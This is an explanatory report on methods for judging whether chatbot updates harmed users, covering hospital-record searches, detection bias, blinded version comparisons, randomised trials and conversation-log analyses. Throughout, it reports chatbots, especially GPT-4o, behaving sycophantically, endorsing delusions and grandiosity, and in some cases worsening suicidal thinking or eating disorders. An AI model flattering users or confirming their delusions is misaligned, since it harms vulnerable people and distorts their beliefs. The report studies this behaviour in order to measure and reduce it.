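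### The Danish records and detection bias

The Danish study started from a concern that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised in an August 2023 editorial. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, screened notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

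The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and agreed that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these. In six, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-harm. Five had used it to fixate on calories, which aggravated an eating disorder. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

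Notes about potentially harmful use clearly increased over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of the real cases, because clinicians in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots. If staff record only a few of the cases they could, the count could rise a lot without any change in patients.

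News coverage can cause detection bias in hospital records, just as it can cause a reporting wave. A psychiatrist who has read about chatbot delusions is more likely to ask what a patient does online, to write the answer down, and to write "ChatGPT" where a note from 2023 might have said "the internet", which a keyword search for "ChatGPT" would miss. Researchers also choose when to search the records. Psychiatric News reported that clinicians at Vanderbilt did so after noticing more patients with delusions about AI.

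Detection bias further weakens the case against GPT-4o. The estimates of 21 and 25 expected cases assume that clinicians were equally likely to mention a chatbot in a patient's record before and after May 2024. If they became twice as likely to do so after that date, the estimate based on American surveys rises from 21 to 24, the number observed. The estimate based on worldwide users rises from 25 to between 26 and 27.

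Bergson and colleagues recommend routine assessment. Asking every new patient the same questions would make future comparisons much fairer, but it can't add what the older notes left out, and the jump in recorded cases when a hospital starts asking would look like an outbreak.

### Counting every first episode

Researchers can count all first psychotic episodes, not only those where the records mention a chatbot. A person admitted with a first episode gets a diagnosis either way, so the total shouldn't rise just because psychiatrists have become more interested in ChatGPT.

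However, a small effect is hard to detect in a large total. In a hospital system that treats 400 first episodes a year, the yearly total would typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400, through chance alone. Even if a chatbot had caused the illness of all 17 of Vanderbilt's first-episode patients in the same year, such a system's total would still look normal. In a country with 100,000 first episodes a year, the chance variation is only about 0.3%, but a change in cannabis laws or in the number of psychiatric beds could easily move the total by more than that.

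Counting only first episodes would also leave out people who were already ill, such as the 11 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients who had been psychotic before. Counting all psychiatric admissions would include such patients, but any effect would be harder to detect because the total is even larger.

Counting every case works best for very rare illnesses, such as childhood narcolepsy, which causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) reports that doctors in Finland diagnosed it in 54 children in 2010, 17 times the usual number. Fifty of them had received Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, in the eight months before their symptoms began. Chance or a new referral policy is unlikely to explain a rise from about three cases a year to 54. But narcolepsy often goes unrecognised, so doctors who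 had heard about the vaccine might have found cases they would otherwise have missed.

### Ending follow-up before the publicity

To deal with that possibility, *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) ended its main analysis on 15 August 2010, the day before the Swedish drug regulator issued a press release about narcolepsy after Pandemrix and Finnish media took up the story. The researchers dated each case by the first time a nurse, doctor or other professional recorded a complaint of daytime sleepiness. They judged that date less open to media influence than the date of diagnosis or the parents' memories.

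The study covered every child in Finland born from 1991 to 2005, about 916,000 in all, of whom 75% had the vaccine. Each child's time counted as unvaccinated until the day of the injection and as vaccinated from then on.

| Follow-up from January 2009 | Vaccinated cases | Unvaccinated cases | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the start of publicity, August 2010 | 46 | 7 | 12.7 (6.1 to 30.8) |
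| To the end of 2010 | 57 | 7 | 11.4 (5.6 to 27.5) |

In the main analysis, the rates were 9.0 cases per 100,000 person-years with the vaccine and 0.7 without it. Publicity led doctors to diagnose children faster, and the average time from specialist referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42. But the rate ratio was already above 12 with the months of publicity excluded, so news coverage can't have created the difference.

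Ending follow-up in this way doesn't remove all the bias. The study would still count a child who first complained of sleepiness in May 2010 but whom doctors diagnosed only because of the August news. Nohynek and colleagues' other analyses, which used different dates of onset and earlier cut-offs, are therefore useful. The earliest cut-off was 22 February 2010, when one of the researchers first told colleagues that a patient's narcolepsy might be linked to swine flu. The lower end of the confidence interval stayed well above 1 in every analysis except the one that combined this cut-off with the date of diagnosis. The exception is unsurprising, since few children who fell ill that winter would have had a diagnosis by then.

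An early cut-off leaves fewer cases to analyze. In Finland it removed 11 of 64, but the effect was large enough to detect in the remaining 53. At Vanderbilt, stopping at the end of March 2025, before the complaints about sycophancy, would keep only about a third of the user-time in the earlier table. If cases were proportional to user-time, about 9 of the 28 would remain.

The method also requires a date on which publicity began, which Finland had. For chatbots, Østergaard's editorial appeared in 2023, and an abstract of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, dates media concern to the release of ChatGPT. The method suits an update that nobody notices for several months. The April 2025 update had no such period, because users complained at once.

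### Outcomes that the update cannot affect

When no quiet period exists, researchers can try to measure the bias with a *negative control outcome*, which the update cannot affect but publicity or user growth can. If this outcome rises after the update, something other than the update is raising the numbers.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* recounts a well-known example involving flu vaccines. Older people who got the vaccine went to hospital less often during the flu season than those who did not. But the difference was nearly the same before the season began, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. The vaccinated people must have been healthier to begin with.

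According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a good control meets two conditions. The exposure must not cause it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. The neutral notes in the Vanderbilt and Danish records fit the second condition badly. A psychiatrist who has started writing down chatbot use might also record that a patient asks ChatGPT for recipes, but after reading about chatbot delusions, the psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a patient discusses prophecy with it. The notes may also fail the first condition, if an update makes people use the chatbot more for everything.

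Vanderbilt's 28 patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use are a closer match, because publicity would also make clinicians ask them about AI. But news about AI can supply the content of a delusion, and some of these patients may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it.

Cases involving a different company's chatbot would probably be a better control. An update to ChatGPT can't worsen the delusions of someone who uses only a rival product, whereas a psychiatrist who has read about the problem will ask about every chatbot. Suppose that in the six months before an update, clinicians record 10 psychosis cases involving ChatGPT and 5 involving a rival that doesn't change. In the six months afterwards, they record 30 and 10. ChatGPT cases tripled, but the rival's doubled, which suggests that better detection or growing use accounts for much of the rise. If both products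 gained users at the same pace and publicity affected both equally, the rate ratio for the update is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

This correction makes the estimate less precise because it now depends on four small counts instead of two. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.5. Either of the two provisos can also be false. Epoch AI found that monthly users of Google's Gemini increased by about 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's increased by 5%, so an analyst would first have to divide each count by the number of users. News stories that name ChatGPT may lead clinicians to ask about ChatGPT in particular. Some clinicians also write "ChatGPT" for any chatbot, which would count some of the control's cases as ChatGPT cases.

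Controls can mislead. *Negative controls* explains that a control may stay unchanged because two biases cancel out, or change because of a problem that the main comparison doesn't share. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to state before the analysis which bias they expect, its direction, and what they will count as no effect. An analyst who picks the control afterwards can choose one that makes the update look harmless or harmful.

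## Tests of model versions and randomised trials on people

Complaints and hospital records concern real users, but user growth and publicity distort both. Researchers can avoid these distortions by splitting the claim that an update harmed people into two parts and testing each by experiment. The first part is that the update changed what the chatbot says, and the second is that answers of the new kind harm the people who read them. Only the second test needs human subjects, and the answers they read don't have to come from the updated model.

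### Sending the same prompts to both versions

Researchers test whether an update changed a chatbot's answers by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions. Raters then score the answers without knowing which version produced them. Because the prompts are identical, a change in the number or kind of users can't explain a difference. Nor can a surge in user reports, since the test doesn't rely on them.

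Chance can still produce a difference between two versions' results, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose researchers send the same 100 prompts to each version, and raters judge 24 of the old version's answers harmful and 36 of the new version's. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 15% to 33% and 27% to 45%. But the researchers can compare the versions prompt by prompt. Say 20 prompts drew a harmful answer from both versions, 4 from only the old one and 16 from only the new one. If the versions were equally harmful, the 20 prompts on which only one version's answer was harmful should split about evenly between them. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1 time in 85, so the increase is probably real even though the intervals overlap.

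Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send to ChatGPT, and 79 similar messages without psychotic content. In late August 2025 they sent all 158 to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version that people can use without an account. Clinicians rated the answers blind. All three versions were much more likely to answer inappropriately when the message was psychotic, and the free version did worst. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) compares the free version's answers to psychotic messages with its answers to ordinary ones, though the title is easy to misread as a comparison with the other versions.

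The differences between versions were less clear. According to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a news release about the study, the confidence intervals overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version. The study also can't establish what happened in April 2025, because Shen and colleagues tested the GPT-4o that OpenAI offered four months later.

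### Long conversations

Each of those messages started a new chat, whereas many people who became deluded had been talking to a chatbot for weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference a long conversation makes. A researcher talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave five models either the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, presenting the chatbot's replies as each model's own. They followed this with the same test messages, including one in which Lee suggests stopping his psychiatric medication.

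Raters scored four risky behaviours from 0 to 3, including accepting the delusion as true and giving advice on how to act on it. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no conversation history, 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.12 overall, and its answers became safer as the history grew. A test that used only opening messages would have missed most of GPT-4o's risky behaviour.

The GPT-4o in this test was the original version from May 2024, and its flattery was fairly mild. So GPT-4o could reinforce delusions a year before the April update, but the test can't show whether the update made this problem worse. Testing that would require comparing the updated version with the one from late March 2025, not with a model released in December.

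As with the rate ratios earlier, how harmful a model looks in these tests depends on which model it is compared with. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real transcripts from people harmed by chatbot conversations. In their *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o treated the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance at a rate of 45%, compared with 24% for GPT-4 Turbo and 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's rate was about twice that of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and more than six times that of GPT-5.4, which did not exist when GPT-4o was released.

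Lee's messages in the reused conversation were replies to GPT-5, so Nicholls and colleagues measured how each model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often it would have led Lee into one. This kind of test would miss an update that made a chatbot more likely to start a delusion but no worse with people who are already deluded.

Researchers can test a chatbot over a whole conversation by having another model play the user and react to each answer. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 such conversations with nine chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Newer versions generally behaved less worryingly than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Worrying behaviour increased as conversations went on, especially when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. But the model playing the user had instructions to provoke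 a failure, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to what a typical vulnerable person would encounter.

### Saving answers before a version disappears

These tests can't be run after a company withdraws the old version, unless someone saved its answers. For the April 2025 update, people outside OpenAI had about four days to save them.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their views on abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and then ask whether abortion should be legal. In July, Timoneda repeated the same conversations with Grok 4.3 to compare the two releases. Nobody could query Grok 3 by then, so the comparison depended on having saved the February conversations.

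A model judge scored the answers from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). Grok 4.3, the newer version, had stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives, a change that barely showed in the overall average. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, that average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. When the models took a position with strongly liberal users, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how hard the user had pressed.

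Political opinions aren't psychiatric harm, but an update could affect delusions unevenly too. It might make a chatbot more careful with most people but less careful with someone who hasn't slept for three days, and the average would barely change. So researchers should report results separately for different kinds of user. An archive also needs prompts from people in trouble, and someone has to choose them before knowing what the next update will change.

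### The same name in the app and the API

Most researchers test chatbots through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. Most users type into an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters, memory or a system that passes sensitive conversations to another model. So a model with the same name can give different answers in the app or website than through the API.

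In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Another model played a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. Research assistants scored each reply for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions, and the researchers added up the scores.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with four newer chatbots, based on 57,000 answers about personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit. An answer counted as sycophantic if, for example, it accepted a self-serving account of the conflict or took the side of the person asking.

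| Model | Measure | App | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Harmful-behaviour score per turn | 7.40 | 12.70 |
| GPT-5 | Harmful-behaviour score per turn | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | Sycophantic answers | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophantic answers | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sycophantic answers | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Sycophantic answers | 60.5% | 68.3% |

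GPT-4o did worse through the API than in the app, while three of the four newer chatbots were more sycophantic in the app. The two studies measured different behaviours, but even within the second study, the fourth chatbot, DeepSeek, went against the trend. So a researcher can't apply a standard correction to an API result to estimate what app users saw.

The gap between app and API changed from one version to the next, so comparing versions doesn't cancel it out. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the harmful-behaviour score fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but only 3.3 in the app. Testing only the API would have overstated the improvement for ordinary users.

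Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. They compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an earlier benchmark by one of the co-authors. Both tests used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help). By October, helpful behaviour was more common. The conversations weren't identical, since the simulated user reacts to each reply, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

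A test should therefore use the app when the claim is about app users, and should record the date as well as the model's name. Such a test may still miss some effects. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats without memory, which kept the conversations from affecting one another but also removed a feature that may deepen delusions.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Showing that an update made a chatbot more sycophantic doesn't show that it hurt anyone. To test for harm, researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, loneliness, mental health and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

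*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in total. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either supported the narrator or agreed with the Reddit majority, and imagined themselves in the narrator's place.

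In the other experiment, which is closer to real use, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. They then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
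| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. But a single conversation with the sycophantic model still made them about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. This fits OpenAI's experience with its thumbs-up signal in April 2025.

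These experiments are good evidence that sycophancy changes what people think and intend just after a chat, but not that anyone went on to lose a friend. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. They found similar results across personalities and backgrounds and conclude that anyone can be susceptible, but that conclusion applies to feeling justified in a quarrel. Whether someone becomes convinced they are a prophet may depend much more on the person.

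### A four-week trial

Dependence and loneliness take longer to develop than an opinion about a quarrel. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The two voices differed in their system prompts as well as their sound. Changing a system prompt is one way to update a chatbot, so the trial resembles a test of an update even though everyone used the same underlying model.

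The differences between groups were small. People who used the engaging voice ended up less lonely than those who used text (a regression coefficient of −0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic (0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

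However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for how long people talked each day, which partly depended on their assigned group. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. If a warmer chatbot harms people by keeping them talking, the adjustment hides that harm, while comparing the groups as assigned would include it.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is observational and randomisation doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

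Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

### From changed answers to harmed users

If a prompt test shows that an update made a chatbot more sycophantic, and a trial shows that sycophancy makes people less willing to apologise, then the update probably had some effect of that kind on its users. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because the models compared in a trial usually differ far more than two successive versions do.

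For example, suppose a trial's sycophantic model endorses what users did 80% of the time and its other model does so 10% of the time, and this difference makes people feel 1.03 points more in the right. An update that raises endorsement from 50% to 57% is a tenth as large a change, so if the effect is proportional, users would feel about 0.1 points more in the right. But the effect may not be proportional, because the first few endorsements might matter most, or people might be unaffected until the chatbot stops disagreeing altogether.

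The evidence that sycophancy leads to psychosis or suicide is much weaker, because trials are too small to detect rare harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, 981 ordinary users would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if none of the 981 had a crisis in four weeks, the true four-week risk could still be as high as about 0.3%. That is nearly 400 times the four-week risk in the earlier example, which assumed 2 crises per million user-weeks.

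Recruiting people at high risk would make harm easier to detect, but researchers can't ethically assign someone with a history of psychosis to a model they expect to encourage delusions. Trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people an update is most likely to hurt. Researchers can use simulated users to test what a chatbot says to such people, but not to measure whether it makes them ill.

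A further difficulty is that people can deteriorate over days or weeks, through lost sleep and withdrawal from others, even if no single answer looks unsafe (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*). The paper also argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. It proposes supervised experiments that compare different levels of sycophancy and measure how sure participants become, whether they still consider contrary evidence and how they sleep that night. Such measures could reveal early signs of trouble in a trial of a few hundred people, long before anyone needed hospital care. But researchers would still have to establish how often those signs lead to illness.

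Experiments also can't show how often real users encountered the changed behaviour, since researchers choose the prompts. Suppose an update raises the share of delusional conversations in which the chatbot agrees with the delusion from 20% to 40%. The update adds 20 harmful conversations per million if one conversation in 10,000 involves a delusion, and 200 if one in 1,000 does. The prompt test would give the same result in both cases, so researchers need logs of real conversations to tell them apart. Only the company can also randomly release the update to some of its live users.

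## Trends in conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots have logs of what users typed and what the model answered. They can use these logs to measure how often worrying conversations happen before and after an update, without waiting for anyone to complain or see a doctor.

Outside researchers mostly depend on people who share their own logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from 19 people harmed by such conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. That percentage doesn't show that GPT-4o was riskier than other models, because GPT-4o may have had a similar share of all chats at the time. The logs also can't give a rate of harm per user, because the researchers chose people who had already been harmed. To get a rate, researchers have to sample conversations without knowing how they turned out.

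### Half a million rated conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in this way. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might agree with a user that the government is following them, declare a user's partner a narcissist, or write every text a user sends to a love interest. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude, which may make distortion more likely. The researchers call this *potential* because they usually can't see what the user went on to believe or do.

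In a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. One week can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It keeps conversations longer if the user rated an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, so Sharma and colleagues used those to study earlier months. They took about 42,857 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November, 563,612 in all.

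The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The share of conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August and then fell somewhat.

### Other explanations for the rise

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, partly because it happened gradually over several months rather than all at once at the release. The rates had also begun to rise before Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released in May.

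Another reason is that users revealed more vulnerability. It rose more steeply than any other amplifying factor, and by November about 4% of the rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become that much harder within a year. They think users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or that more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

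Either change could raise the measured potential for harm even if Claude answered every message as before, because the ratings depend partly on what the user does. For instance, a conversation counts as a potential distortion of values when the user regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts. The rating for distorted beliefs depends more on what Claude says, so an increase in that rating is somewhat better evidence that the model changed. It still depends partly on users, though, because Claude can confirm a delusion only if a user brings one up.

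The people who leave ratings may also have changed for reasons unrelated to vulnerability. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 30 worrying ones and 300 complaints about broken code. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 30 worrying conversations rise from 3% to 3.75% of the total. Software development's share of the rated conversations did shrink. Sharma and colleagues sampled nearly the same number each month, so their sample sizes don't show whether the total number of ratings fell.

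The balance of thumbs up and thumbs down is a partial check on whether changes in how people rated Claude explain the increase in worrying conversations. Thumbs up rose from 72.8% of ratings in December 2024 to 80.8% in March 2025, but only from 81.5% in May to 82.3% in June. The largest change in ratings therefore came months before the sharp increase in worrying conversations. Worrying conversations got thumbs up more often than average. But even if all of them had got thumbs up, and they had remained a constant share of thumbs-up ratings, the growth in the thumbs-up share from December to July would have raised their overall rate by only about 15%. The mix of people leaving thumbs up may still have changed.

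### Why a model could cause a gradual rise

The slow increase is weaker evidence against a model effect than it first appears, because people move to a new version gradually. In December 2025, Claude's users were on at least eight versions, from Sonnet 4.5 (62% of conversations) to Claude 3 Opus (0.02%). Suppose 2% of conversations with an old version are worrying and 4% of those with a new one are, and the new version's share grows to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% over four months. The overall rate rises to 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and then 4%, without a sudden jump, even though the new version doubles the rate as soon as someone switches to it.

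Some effects may also take weeks to develop in each person, as dependence probably does. A new model can change who uses Claude and what they talk about, a possible feedback loop that Sharma and colleagues suggest. Grouping the data by month also smooths the trend a little, since the figure for May includes only ten days of the new models.

The published trend combines all model versions, and a breakdown by version within each month would be more informative. If worrying conversations became just as common among people still using the older versions, the new models could not be the direct cause. If they became more common only with the new versions, that would suggest that the models were responsible, although people who want emotional conversations might choose a different version from people who want help with code. Following the same people as they switched versions would remove much of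 that problem, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately.

### When the mix of topics changes

Topics differ so much in risk that a modest change in the mix of users can move the overall rate. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use.

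Suppose personal topics have a rate of 8% and all other topics have a rate of 1%. If personal topics make up 10% of use, the overall rate is 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.70%. If they grow to 15% of use, the overall rate rises to 0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.05%. That is an increase of about a fifth, although the model answers exactly as before.

*Reweighting* removes this increase. The analyst averages the topics' rates after the update, weighting each topic by its share of conversations before the update. In the table's last row, the update also makes personal conversations worse, and reweighting separates that effect from the change in topics.

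| Situation | Personal share of use | Rate in personal topics | Rate elsewhere | Overall rate | Rate reweighted to the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 8% | 1% | 1.70% | 1.70% |
| After, only the mix changes | 15% | 8% | 1% | 2.05% | 1.70% |
| After, the model also gets worse | 15% | 10% | 1% | 2.35% | 1.90% |

Sharma and colleagues made a simpler version of this check. The six riskiest topics in Claude conversations all became more common, but worrying conversations also became more common within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. However, reweighting by topic can't correct for a shift in users within a broad topic like "mental health", such as from students writing essays about anxiety to people who haven't slept for three days.

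Reweighting also depends on sorting conversations correctly by topic. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of software that infers people's demographic group from their names, explains that misclassification mixes the true groups together and tends to shrink the differences between them. Misclassifying topics would have the same effect. If a classifier in the example above assigned a fifth of personal conversations to other topics, the reweighted rate in the second row would be 1.78% instead of 1.70%, and nearly a quarter of the false increase would remain.

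Adjusting for a change in use hides a real effect if the update caused that change. If a warmer update caused the entire rise in personal topics from 10% to 15% of conversations, reweighting wrongly removes 350 extra worrying conversations per 100,000. If personal topics would have grown to 13% anyway, the rate of worrying conversations without the update would have been 1.91%, and the update is responsible for only 0.14 percentage points. An analyst who doesn't know why the mix changed should report both the raw and the reweighted rates, because only the raw rate includes any effect of the update on what people talk about.

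Over about 14 months, mental health conversations with Claude had higher rates of worrying content in the months when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development the correlation was −0.92. People may have come back to mental health conversations because they liked such answers, but any two series that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Sharma and colleagues add that a topic could gain share even if users disliked such answers everywhere, as long as they disliked them less in that topic than in others.

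The rate per conversation can also understate the change for each person. Suppose someone has 100 conversations a month, 10 of them personal, and adds six more personal ones because the chatbot has become more pleasant to talk to. At the rates above, their expected number of worrying conversations rises by 28%, from 1.70 to 2.18, while the rate per conversation rises by only 21%.

### OpenAI's estimates

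In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

The company published these percentages as current estimates, without matching figures for an earlier period, so they don't show a trend. Its before-and-after figures are about the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. The table shows the estimated fall in answers that did not meet the required standard. The automated column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates, which rose, for example, from 27% to 92% on difficult mental health conversations.

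| Type of conversation | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. This is possibly because OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, while clinicians may have judged the answers differently. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o may also have handled these prompts better than the August version of GPT-5.

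The figures for real conversations are closest to what users experienced, but the mix of conversations may have changed there too. OpenAI had also begun routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changes the conversations each model receives.

No comparable estimate exists for the sycophantic version of April 2025 because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found. If OpenAI kept a sample of conversations from that spring, it could still classify them, as Sharma and colleagues did with old Claude conversations.

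OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three percentages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the number of people in each group may have grown even if the percentages haven't changed. New percentages might not be comparable with the old ones, as OpenAI warned in October 2025, because its detection methods keep changing. The company has since worked on recognising signs of risk spread across many messages, and a count of distressed users based on such a method could rise through detection bias alone.

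### Errors in automated classifiers

People can't read enough conversations to measure rare events. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Companies therefore use models to classify conversations, and these models make mistakes.

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of worrying conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag. The false alarms that OpenAI warned about can make a real change look smaller. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier flags 80% of them along with 0.054% of everyone else. It flags about 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but more than three quarters of those flagged are false alarms. If an update doubled the true share to 0.04%,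 the flagged share would rise only to about 0.086%, an increase of 23%.

A classifier can also produce a false increase if it makes more mistakes with one version's style than with another's. Suppose 2% of conversations are truly worrying with both the old and the new version, and the classifier catches 80% of these with either one. It wrongly flags 1% of the old version's harmless conversations but 2.5% of the new version's, because the new one uses more praise and exclamation marks. The flagged rate rises by 57%, from 2.58% to 4.05%, even though the true rate is still 2%.

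Models that judge text are sensitive to style. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much harmless padding biased the judgments of several models. The bias was 0.55 for a small model and still about 0.13 for much stronger ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong judges remained highly susceptible to several biases. A majority vote among several judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

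Researchers can correct for a classifier's errors if people label a sample of conversations by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The correction needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each version. In the example, the old version's specificity is 99%, and the formula correctly gives a rate of 2%. If the analyst also uses 99% for the new version, the formula gives (0.0405 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 3.9%. The update then appears to have nearly doubled the rate, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rise of 57%. With the new version's own specificity of 97.5%, the formula correctly gives 2%.

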